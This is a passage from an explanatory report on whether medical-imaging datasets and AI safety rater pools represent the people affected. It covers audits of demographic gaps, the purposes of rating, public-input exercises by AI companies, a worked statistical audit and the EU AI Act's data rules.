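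Even 139 sick patients of each sex are too few to compare sensitivity between the sexes with much confidence. With that many, the margin of error is about five points for each sex's sensitivity and about seven for the difference between them. By the standard formula, a study needs about 680 sick patients of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 85%. If a tenth of the people tested have the disease, that means testing about 6,800 people of each sex. Few of the published datasets are close to that size, so a report of "no significant difference between men and women" will often mean only that the study was small.

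### A vision-language model compared with radiologists

A performance audit is more informative if it compares the system with the doctors it would assist or replace. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without a preset list of diseases. To test for pneumonia, a user supplies the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which one fits the image better.

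On 666 X-rays from the CheXpert collection, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists or more accurate, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 for the three findings in the main comparison. Yang and colleagues then measured under-diagnosis, the share of people with a finding whom the model or radiologist wrongly cleared. The gaps between women and men, young and old, and Black and White patients were larger for the model than for the radiologists, and they were especially large between Black women and White men.

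The direction of this result is plausible, but the evidence for its size is weak. About 5% of the images in the full CheXpert collection come from Black patients. If the test set is similar, it has around 36 such images, perhaps half of them from women, and only some of those show any given finding. Yet the paper reports p-values as small as 10<sup>−206</sup>. These values probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same data, a method that produces smaller p-values the more resamples the analyst draws.

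The same problem seems to affect the paper's confidence intervals. In a Spanish collection, the model's miss rate for "multiple nodules" differed between the sexes by 24.1 points, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed this finding. If half came from women, the margin of error should be between 12 and 19 points, rather than about two. For a breathing tube in the windpipe, the gap between the youngest adults and people over 80 was 100 points. The model therefore found every case in one group and none in the other, which is more likely with a handful of cases than with many.

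Two features of the design also favour the radiologists. The researchers averaged three radiologists' results, which reduces chance gaps, but had only one set of results for the model. And radiologists supplied the reference labels, so a mistake common across the profession would not count against the three.

Larger datasets also provide evidence of gaps. On MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly cleared women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than other patients. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups that were wrongly cleared more often were wrongly flagged as ill less often. A shared cut-off produces this pattern when a model gives one group lower scores for illness, as DeepDerm seems to have done for dark skin. But the MIMIC-CXR results rely on the unreliable "no finding" labels described earlier.

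Yang and colleagues suggest that demographic information in the model's features may drive the gaps. A simple classifier using those features could separate Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. The comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice. Finding information about race in the features also does not show that the model uses it in a diagnosis. Adding the patient's group to the text prompt reduced the gaps for some findings but not for pneumonia.

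A conventional model trained on disease labels had larger gaps than CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR but generally smaller gaps on the other datasets, so it is hard to say which type of model is fairer. The findings of an audit at one hospital may also not apply at another.

### Racial disparities across studies

Ojukwu and colleagues' August 2026 review included 27 studies on race and ethnicity in the United States. They concluded that several studies reported lower sensitivity or more under-diagnosis among minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients. They summarised the findings in words and did not estimate an average gap.

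The review offers less evidence than its total of 27 studies suggests. Its criteria exclude narrative reviews, studies of children and AI that does not use images, but the final list includes narrative reviews, a study of waiting times for children in emergency departments, and models that predict sepsis or death from medical records. Several entries concern access to scans and involve no AI. Judging by the review's descriptions, only about four of the 27 compared an imaging system's accuracy between racial, ethnic or underserved groups. One of these is the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues whose labels Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker criticised. The review's main conclusion, that some systems have been less accurate for some groups, is reasonable, but a hospital can't use the review to estimate how common or how large these gaps are.

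*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a broader review from October 2026, cites a chest X-ray study in which the gap in sensitivity between groups was 6 to 7 percentage points for sex, 25 to 27 for age and 23 to 28 for race. The review does not combine its five imaging studies into one estimate because they measured different things. One measured wrongly cleared patients, another gaps in sensitivity for particular diseases, and a third overall accuracy on data with deliberately added bias.

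Better reporting would make future results easier to combine. Of the 87 publications in that review, 83% gave the size of each group, but only 44% gave the uncertainty of its results and 36% explained the cut-off. Seven described monitoring fairness after a system went into use.

### Skin tone is hard to measure

Every audit by group depends on correct records of who belongs to each group. Patients usually report their own age and sex, though Yang and colleagues note that some demographic records come from doctors. Skin tone is harder to determine because few medical records include it and auditors often have to judge it from a photograph.

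The usual tool, the Fitzpatrick scale, sorts people by how their skin burns or tans in the sun. A rater who assigns a type from a photograph is guessing that reaction from the skin's colour in the image, which varies with the lighting, the camera and the part of the body. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites researchers who question whether the scale gives valid or repeatable results for this purpose. The meta-analysis that found a 0.07 lower AUC on darker skin depends on skin types assigned in this way.

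When raters sort images by skin tone, random mistakes make a real gap in accuracy look smaller. Suppose a system detects 90% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin, and that raters put a fifth of each group in the other group. If the groups are equal in size, the measured rates will be 86% and 74%, so a gap of 20 points will appear as 12. Mistakes that depend on the image can have the opposite effect. If raters tend to classify underexposed photographs as dark skin, and the system does badly on underexposed photographs, the audit will find a gap in accuracy even if skin tone makes no difference.

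*Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* (2026) used software to classify skin in the figures of open-access papers by one consistent rule, and checked the software against one dermatologist. It found too much light skin and too little dark skin in every orthopaedic specialty over a decade. The result was the same whether the figures were compared with estimates for the United States or with a deliberately diverse reference population, which makes it more convincing. But agreement with one dermatologist shows only that the software matches that person's judgement. Another dermatologist might draw the line between medium and dark skin elsewhere, which would change the measured shortfall of dark skin.

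## Should raters mirror the public, the users or the experts?

Auditors of medical archives have to choose a comparison population, such as all residents or all patients who have had a scan, and the choice can change the result several-fold. Developers face the same choice with raters, but they first have to decide what the raters are for, because a pool that suits one purpose can be useless for another. A company may want raters to apply its own policy, to tell it something it doesn't know, or to settle a dispute on everyone's behalf.

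### Three purposes of rating

Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto calls these purposes extension, evidence and authority in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

Extension means that raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer, so raters should answer as the designers would, and designers can change labels they disagree with. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they treated 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft minimum when choosing raters.

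Raters who supply evidence give designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dose is dangerous, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Coyne cites the example of Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, in which the researchers let crowd workers interpret both words as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement.

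Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, and they needn't claim that their answer is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and says that they must be a random or representative sample of the population and that the company must agree to be bound by their decisions. In "jury learning", which Coyne also puts in this category, the developer keeps much of the power because it chooses which groups' predicted votes decide a label, and in what proportions.

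| Purpose | Suitable pool | How to combine labels | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Majority vote | A label the designers would reject |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Usually majority vote | A label that contradicts the fact |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of that community | Keep the share who hold each view | A split of opinion that differs from the community's |
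| Authority | A random, representative sample | A rule that the losing side can accept as fair, often majority vote | An unfair selection or vote, or a company that overrides the result |

The last column is partly an inference from what Coyne writes about checking labels. High agreement among raters is a good sign when they are judging a matter of fact or applying a policy, but it means little when they are supposed to reflect a divided public.

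Some purposes can't be combined. A company can't pick raters because they agree with its staff and then present their votes as the public's decision. Coyne warns that this would let the company appear to share responsibility for harm while keeping nearly all the control. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because jurors tend to get the facts right and because nobody hand-picked them.

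Vague instructions can accidentally mix the purposes. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harm to use. One rater may apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess about public opinion. Coyne suggests that this explains some of the low agreement in such datasets.

### Who could answer four safety questions?

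**Is the answer factually wrong?** Ratings here serve as evidence about a fact, so pharmacists or doctors should rate the painkiller conversation. A census-matched pool would do badly wherever a misconception is common. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%, so hiring more members of the public would make the verdict less accurate.

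**Does the answer give real help to someone making a weapon?** Coyne doesn't discuss this case, but most of it is also a question of fact. Ordinary raters will tend to flag an alarming answer that contains nothing that works, rather than a dull technical remark that supplies the step a beginner was missing, so the pool should consist of people who know the field. But suppose a stricter filter would stop one more dangerous answer a year and also refuse 2,000 legitimate questions from chemistry students. A weapons specialist can estimate both numbers, but no specialist training determines whether the stricter filter is worth it. That decision belongs to the company (extension) or to the public (authority).

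**Does the answer demean a group?** Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, which would call for a representative pool, but it is less clear which community should set them. In the lynching-tree conversation from DICES, 59% of raters called the reply unsafe. If each group voted as it did there, about 48% of a pool that was 60% White and 12% Black would call it unsafe, and a majority vote would no longer flag it. The group rates are too uncertain for this to be more than an illustration. A census-matched pool is right for measuring what the whole country thinks of the reply, but it can't show what Black Americans think unless it includes enough of them and someone reports their answers separately.

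Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should take sides in politics. Coyne recommends giving raters the authority to decide, which makes a census-matched pool a natural choice, although a chatbot available in a hundred countries has no single census to match. The paper's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but argues that the decision to refuse needs democratic input. This is debatable, because a representative pool could then vote to withhold a well-established fact. Coyne also acknowledges that companies have a reputational interest, and perhaps a free-speech interest, in how their products talk, which supports leaving the choice to them.

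Since a single chatbot answer can raise all four questions, Coyne recommends separate rater pools for separate qualities. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict. Coyne points out that developers who ask for a single overall rating make the same decision without stating it.

### The public and the users

One argument for mirroring the general public is that AI affects people whether or not they use it. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that Americans distrust both AI and the institutions in charge of it, and that involving the public would help rebuild legitimacy. According to *AI and Democratic Publics*, supporters of randomly selected citizens' panels also argue that a large and diverse random group pools more knowledge and reaches better solutions, without the polarisation of ordinary politics.

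Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a panel of a hundred randomly selected Americans who would spend three months learning about AI, then choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out how a model should behave. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three.

Even on a representative panel, the majority can outvote the people who are harmed. Suppose that 90% of a group that makes up 5% of the population find an answer demeaning, as do 20% of everyone else. The overall figure is 23.5%, so the answer easily passes a majority vote. Reporting the percentage doesn't help much, because mild dislike spread evenly across the population could produce the same figure. Coyne notes that people can more readily accept losing a vote if they expect to win others, but a group repeatedly targeted by the same kind of content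 has no such expectation. Small groups may also be missing from the panel, since a random panel of 100 has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

"The public" may also be unable to decide anything as a single body. Menezes and Pozen (2025), writing about public law, think it may be impossible to fully rescue the idea that it can, and propose identifying and empowering several coherent publics instead. For rating, that might mean one panel of parents and another of nurses, but someone would have to choose the panels.

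Users know from experience which answers misled them and which refusals wasted their time, and developers can reach them in large numbers. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask its users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. A survey firm would struggle to match that range, and many people in a census-matched pool would never have tried the product they were judging.

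A pool of users leaves out people affected only by others' use of the product, such as a job applicant whom a company rejects with a chatbot's help or a woman whose photograph a stranger alters. It also leaves out people who tried the product and gave up on it. Leaving these groups out can change the results. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes poll results in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

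### Those exposed to a harm and those who study it

One argument for giving extra weight to the people most exposed to a harm is that they are best placed to notice it. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. If raters are meant to detect harms, including a wide range of people matters more than matching each group's share of the population. Another argument is about fairness, since someone whom a stricter filter would only inconvenience arguably has less at stake than someone who would face abuse without it.

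Somebody must still decide who counts as exposed, and that decision can determine the outcome in advance. Refusals also cause harm, and survivors of abuse don't all have the same interests. A filter that blocks explicit descriptions of abuse may protect some survivors from distress but prevent others from getting advice. Members of a group often disagree, as Asian women did in DICES, so a few volunteers or an advocacy organisation may not speak for the rest. If ten exposed groups each had a veto and independently objected to 5% of answers, together they would block about 40%.

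The case for using experts is clearest when a question has a factual answer, and experts have become more important as models have improved. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, recalls that test designers first asked undergraduates to label questions, then PhD students, and now specialists in each field. Brand adds that the specialists are sometimes slightly wrong, and according to the article, models now catch some of their mistakes.

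Random slips like these are fairly easy to correct with a second opinion. Blind spots that a whole profession shares are harder to correct, because more experts from the same profession will confirm the mistake. Such blind spots may explain why DIVE's policy raters passed so many images that the public considered biased, and why dermatologists missed more cancers on dark skin.

Experts may also overlook whole topics. In *The need for trust*, the AI company Imbue analysed about 1,200 comments that individuals had sent to a US government agency about AI accountability. Job losses and copyright came up much more often than discrimination or uncontrollable systems, the topics that many AI experts prioritise. The commenters chose to write in, so they don't represent Americans in general, but a test designed only by those experts might have left out the commenters' concerns.

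This dispute dates back at least to the 1920s, when the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could master the facts on which modern government depends. The philosopher John Dewey replied that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. *Experimental Publics* applies their debate to the evaluation of generative AI, where a few companies can spend billions of dollars on models and ordinary citizens have little power over them. Dewey's division of labour works well for the painkiller question, where patients can report that an answer confused them and pharmacists can correct the dose. But it doesn't settle how much harm to one group should count against convenience for another. People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about that, so better data on raters won't resolve it.

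### Dai on the limits of public feedback

Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Who is the public?* after running a workshop on public feedback about AI in August 2026. Dai believes that people have important things to report about their experience of AI, that decision-makers rarely listen, and that turning these reports into evaluations could give them influence. But "the public" can mean several groups, and the choice of group affects which concerns look important.

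Researchers can study users through what they write. Dai used posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT to learn about the system's wider effects. Conversations and posts show people using AI for their own purposes, but they don't reveal why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. Dai also describes how hard it is for outsiders to reconstruct usage data that companies own.

Recruiting participants for a study or poll gives researchers more control, but the setting is less natural and who takes part is again a problem. Dai writes that a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. People at the workshop weren't sure how this affects who signs up. It could plausibly favour people with few better-paid options or people who enjoy surveys, and census tables record neither trait. Dai advises reading no more than one significant figure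 into a poll, though a poll can still show that people are broadly unhappy. By that standard, a developer could learn almost nothing from a result of 52% against 48%.

A third option is to let anyone report a problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting individuals' reports about systems already in use and combining them into an evaluation. This can uncover problems that no researcher thought to ask about. But the number of reports doesn't reliably show how common a problem is. If one community sends in 50 complaints and another of the same size sends ten, the first may have suffered more harm, or its members may be more likely to complain.

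### What companies have done with public input

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes one of the better-documented exercises. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might reasonably differ.

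OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from support for the Spec.

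Researchers and a reasoning model then drafted changes to the Spec, and these changes went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new one allowed political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and added that this applied to any topic, politician or party. The change mostly clarified an existing rule. OpenAI reorganised the whole Spec in October 2026.

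The proposals that OpenAI did not adopt show more clearly who had the final say. According to the same summary, many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said matched its own intentions but needed more work on safeguards. Both decisions are defensible, since participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people used the feature. In Coyne's terms, though, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI also did not ask them whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

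Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released more of the data from this exercise in *CoVal*. Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full dataset keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible ones. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked. The shorter version contains neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the participant pool.

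The full version weights each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore scores 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single participant wrote and rated 10. This keeps unusual views from being outvoted, but it also gives one person's whim as much weight as the moderate support of 16 people.

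In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. Choosing the answers the crowd prefers on average would regularly give individuals an answer they liked less, as with the most popular model in PRISM.

Giving members of the public more information before asking for their views combines public judgement with expert knowledge. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies took part in the project. Participants read briefing materials that outside academics and civil-society groups had checked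 for balance, put questions to experts and talked in small groups. Whoever writes the briefing materials can still influence the result.

The participants were wary of letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them directly, and disliked agents guessing from their location or language. Neither Stanford's account nor Meta's identifies a product or policy that any of the companies changed as a result.

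## How can one check whether a dataset or rater pool represents the people affected?

Once a developer has decided whom its raters should represent, it can check how well they do so with a seven-step audit. The same steps apply to patients in an archive, conversations in a test set and the raters who judge them, but an auditor has to repeat the steps for each.

Suppose a company is safety-testing a chatbot it plans to launch in one country. It has 200 raters label the same 100 answers to difficult prompts, and will launch the chatbot if fewer than 30% of the labels are "unsafe".

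### From the decision to the population figures

The auditor first writes down the decision and the target population. Here the company is deciding whether to launch and wants to know what the country's adults would think of the answers. The auditor can look up "the country's adults" in a census, but "a diverse pool" is too vague for that. A different question, such as which answers upset a small minority, would need a different audit.

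The second step is to choose which traits to compare. Earlier data, a pilot or a plausible argument should connect each trait with the result. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, uses a similar rule to choose its "contextualised groups of interest". *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) defines these as people who share traits with a known or suspected link to unequal health outcomes, given what the AI system is for. A group can combine traits, such as age and gender. The auditor should settle the list before seeing any results, because testing 20 irrelevant traits at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

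Third, the auditor needs population figures in the same categories as the pool's records. A census may count people of mixed ethnicity separately while a rating platform makes them pick one group, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable even if both are accurate. The population figures should also be recent and cover the same age range as the pool. This step is harder if the target population is a product's users, because a company may know what its users type but not their ethnicity or education.

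### Comparing the shares

Suppose that the company's auditor chooses ethnicity, and that the country has three ethnic groups.

| Group | Share of the raters | Share of the country's adults | Answers the group's raters call unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The fourth step uses only the two columns of shares. With $s_g$ for a group's share of the pool and $t_g$ for its share of the target population, a simple measure of the mismatch is half the sum of the absolute differences:

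$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |s_g - t_g| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20.$$

This distance is the fraction of the pool that the company would have to replace with people from other groups to match the population, which here is 40 of the 200 raters. Even a random sample would differ from the population by chance. With these population shares, the distance would typically be about 0.04 for a random sample of 200 adults and about 0.12 for a sample of 20. Chance could therefore explain a distance of 0.20 among 20 raters, but not among 200.

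### Comparing the results

The distance doesn't show whether the mismatch affects the answer. For that, the auditor needs the last column of the table. The pool reports

$$0.60 \times 20 + 0.30 \times 30 + 0.10 \times 50 = 26\%$$

of labels as unsafe, while the target population would report

$$0.40 \times 20 + 0.35 \times 30 + 0.25 \times 50 = 31\%.$$

The pool is below the company's limit of 30% and the population is above it.

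If all three groups had called 28% of the answers unsafe, the overall rate would have been 28% in both the pool and the population, even with a distance of 0.20. In general, the error in the overall rate can't exceed the distance multiplied by the gap between the strictest and the most lenient group. In the example, that limit is 0.20 × 30 = 6 percentage points, and the actual error is 5. If the groups differed by at most two points, the same pool's error would be at most 0.4 points. An auditor therefore needs both the distance and the gap to work out how large the error could be.

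Equal overall rates are not enough for every purpose. If groups A and C each flagged 28 of the 100 answers but chose different ones, the mix of raters would not affect the launch decision, but it would affect a safety filter trained on their labels. The auditor should therefore also compare the groups by topic.

The fifth step is to account for the uncertainty in these comparisons. Suppose individual raters typically differ from their group's average by about 20 points. Group A has 120 raters, so its rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Group C has only 20, so its measured rate is 50% but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 59%. The estimate of 31% for the whole population has a margin of about 3 points, so the company can't be sure whether the true figure is above or below its limit.

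The pool's figure of 26% also has a margin of error of about 3 points, so even the top of its range is below 30%. Someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the chatbot had clearly passed. The margin accounts for chance in which members of each group took part, but not for the wrong mix of groups. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

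An outside auditor can't do this step when a developer publishes no results by group. An overall accuracy or sensitivity can at best give a lower bound on each group's score.

### Changing the assumptions

The sixth step is to recalculate the result with other populations and group rates that someone could reasonably defend.

| Assumption | Unsafe rate in the target population |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 31% |
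| Only likely users count, and they are 55% A, 30% B and 15% C | 27.5% |
| The census is old, and the true shares are now 35%, 35% and 30% | 32.5% |
| Group C's true rate is 41%, the bottom of its range | about 29% |
| Group C's true rate is 60%, because its stricter members did not volunteer | 33.5% |

The result crosses the limit in two of the four alternatives. The auditor can also calculate that, with the original shares, the chatbot passes if group C's true rate is below 46% and fails if it is above. This threshold is more useful to the company than a more precise estimate of the 31%, because it shows that the decision depends on 20 people. The company could then spend its remaining budget on raters from group C. If every defensible assumption had given a rate between 20% and 25%, the mismatch would not have affected this decision.

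The last step is to report what is missing, including how many people in each group declined, quit or failed a quality check. Suppose the company had recruited 230 raters, 40 of them from group C, and had then removed 30 people for failing checks, 20 of them from C. Group C would have been 17% of the recruits and 10% of the final pool. The checks would then account for about half of its shortfall, so the company should examine them before blaming recruitment.

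### What can defeat an audit

An audit can't find a mismatch on a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose a rater pool matches the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but only a fifth of the pool is religious, compared with half of the population. If religious raters call 45% of answers unsafe and others call 20% unsafe, the pool's average will be 25% instead of 32.5%, even though an audit of the recorded traits would show no mismatch. One partial remedy is to ask the raters a few questions from a good national survey, such as how often they attend religious services, and compare their answers with the survey's results.

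Alderman and colleagues warn that merged categories such as "other" and "mixed" can hide people, and that researchers sometimes delete patients who don't fit any category, such as those who are neither male nor female. In the worked example, group C might be two groups that the company merged. Suppose 15 of its 20 raters come from a group that calls 60% of answers unsafe, and five come from one that calls 20% unsafe. The average is then 50%, but if the two groups are equally large in the population, the correct average is 40%. Using that figure lowers the overall rate from 31% to 28.5%, so the chatbot would pass instead of failing.

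Splitting groups more finely can breach the raters' privacy. Dividing group C's 20 raters by two genders and three age bands would create six subgroups of about three people each, and anyone who could identify the people in a subgroup would learn from the published results roughly how they voted. A company can protect its raters by withholding results for small groups, but the audit depends on those results.

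Volunteers may also differ from the rest of their group. DIVE's raters, for example, had all agreed to see harmful images, so they may have differed in this way. Comparing raters with a census would not reveal the difference, but researchers can get some idea of it by offering more pay or by recontacting a random sample of people who refused.

Finally, the labels may measure the wrong thing. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm meant to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as the label for how ill each patient was. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were. A dataset with the right share of Black patients would have had the same fault, so an auditor also has to check how the labels were produced.

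### Records that make an audit possible

Most of these steps need information that only the dataset's creators have. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Croissant-RAI, a standard format for publishing that information. It provides 20 fields with fixed names, in a file that accompanies the data and that search engines can read. Earlier proposals mostly had creators write an essay about their dataset, which software can't easily search or compare.

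Separate fields record the raters' demographics, the number of labels per item, the instructions, the platform and any software that helped with labelling. Another field covers how individual ratings became the final labels, including any systematic disagreement between demographic groups. Together, these fields could supply much of the information needed for the fourth and fifth steps.

Jain and colleagues filled in the format for the smaller DICES set. The demographics field gives separate totals for gender, age group and ethnicity, so a reader can't tell from it that only nine of the raters were White men.

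The format is also less machine-readable than its name suggests, because 19 of its 20 fields hold free text. A program can tell whether a creator has filled in the demographics field, but it can't reliably compare a free-text description with census figures. The format also has no field for the target population's shares, so someone else has to supply them. A completed field can also be wrong. In the paper's own example for ROOTS, a huge collection of text for training language models, the entry for biases describes safety ratings "for each conversation", which seems to belong to DICES. Even so, a free-text description of the raters is much better than the usual lack of one, and a standard field makes omissions easier to notice.

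STANDING Together's *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023) covers similar ground for health data. Its 29 recommendations are divided between people who create datasets and people who use them. Creators should describe who is in the data and what its limitations are. Users should investigate whether those limitations make a system work worse for some groups.

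The project reached these recommendations by a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals, read one another's comments and vote again. The first online round had 194 participants from 25 countries, the second had 106, and a third, on a single late proposal, had 71. Then 26 people met in Birmingham and kept only the items that at least 70% of them supported. The participants were unpaid and came largely through invitations, social media and personal contacts, so the consensus is among people who already cared about the subject. That matters less for advice than for an opinion poll, because readers can judge the recommendations on their merits.

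Alderman and colleagues stress that the recommendations are not a checklist. This is sensible, because no fixed list of traits suits every disease, but it makes compliance harder to verify. They want creators to treat an honest account of a dataset's flaws as valuable, and users to treat the absence of one as a flaw in itself. According to the project's glossary, labels can come from experts or an algorithm and can be subjective, but the glossary defines groups of interest as groups of patients, not of the doctors who label their scans.

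### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers tests like the one in the worked example. It points out that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. It describes a safety test as measuring whether a model did the right thing with a given input, so somebody has to define the right thing.

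Anthropic recommends that psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk, help decide what counts as harmful and what a good answer would look like, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In a separate document, Anthropic advises involving experts particularly in cases on the border between pass and fail. The choice of judge matters most in those cases, as the contested images in DIVE showed.

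Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Business Standard reports that such a judge may pass an answer containing harmful information because it also contains a warning. Anthropic's separate document therefore recommends calibrating automated judges against experts' labels and publishing how often the two agree. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company also wants developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their test settings so that others can repeat the test.

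The recommendations that Business Standard and Ryan describe concern the judges' expertise, not whether the judges resemble the people a system affects. They are good advice for the factual parts of safety, but they don't replace an audit of the people whose labels serve as the standard. If an automated judge perfectly reproduced the labels of the 200 raters in the example, it would also report 26%, and a check against those raters would find nothing wrong. A check against a panel of experts who share a blind spot would fail in the same way.

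### What the EU and US rules cover

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act legally requires representative data for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, education and credit decisions, as well as many medical devices. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page, the data that companies use for training, validation and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". "To the best extent possible", the data must also contain no errors and leave out nothing that the system's purpose calls for. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the requirement sound stricter than it is.

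Article 10 also requires some of the steps of an audit. According to the copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal, companies must state what they assume the data measure and represent, look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and identify gaps in the data. The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", which is probably right because a distance of 0.20 can be harmless for one purpose and decisive for another. However, this leaves room for companies and regulators to disagree about whether a dataset meets the standard.

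The Act doesn't make clear whether the duty extends to raters. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's binding articles, says that datasets "including the labels" should be sufficiently representative, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Representative labels could mean that each diagnosis appears in realistic proportion, or that the labels reflect the judgements of the people affected. Only the second reading would require a company to check who its raters are. Article 10 lists labelling among the operations that companies must manage properly, but it doesn't say who should do it.

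As of December 2026, none of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and credit decisions | 2 December 2027 |
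| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when Article 10 starts to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. An AI system that reads X-rays and goes on sale in early 2028 could therefore be exempt for years. Article 10 also does not cover safety ratings for an ordinary chatbot, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. But the Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content.

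The Omnibus also eases one of the privacy limits on audits. EU law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not age or sex. A new Article 4a, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that other developers, and organisations that use AI systems, may do so too, but only to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This permission does not help if the data were never collected. Raters are easier to audit than patients because a company can ask for their consent to record such data when it hires them, as the DICES team did.

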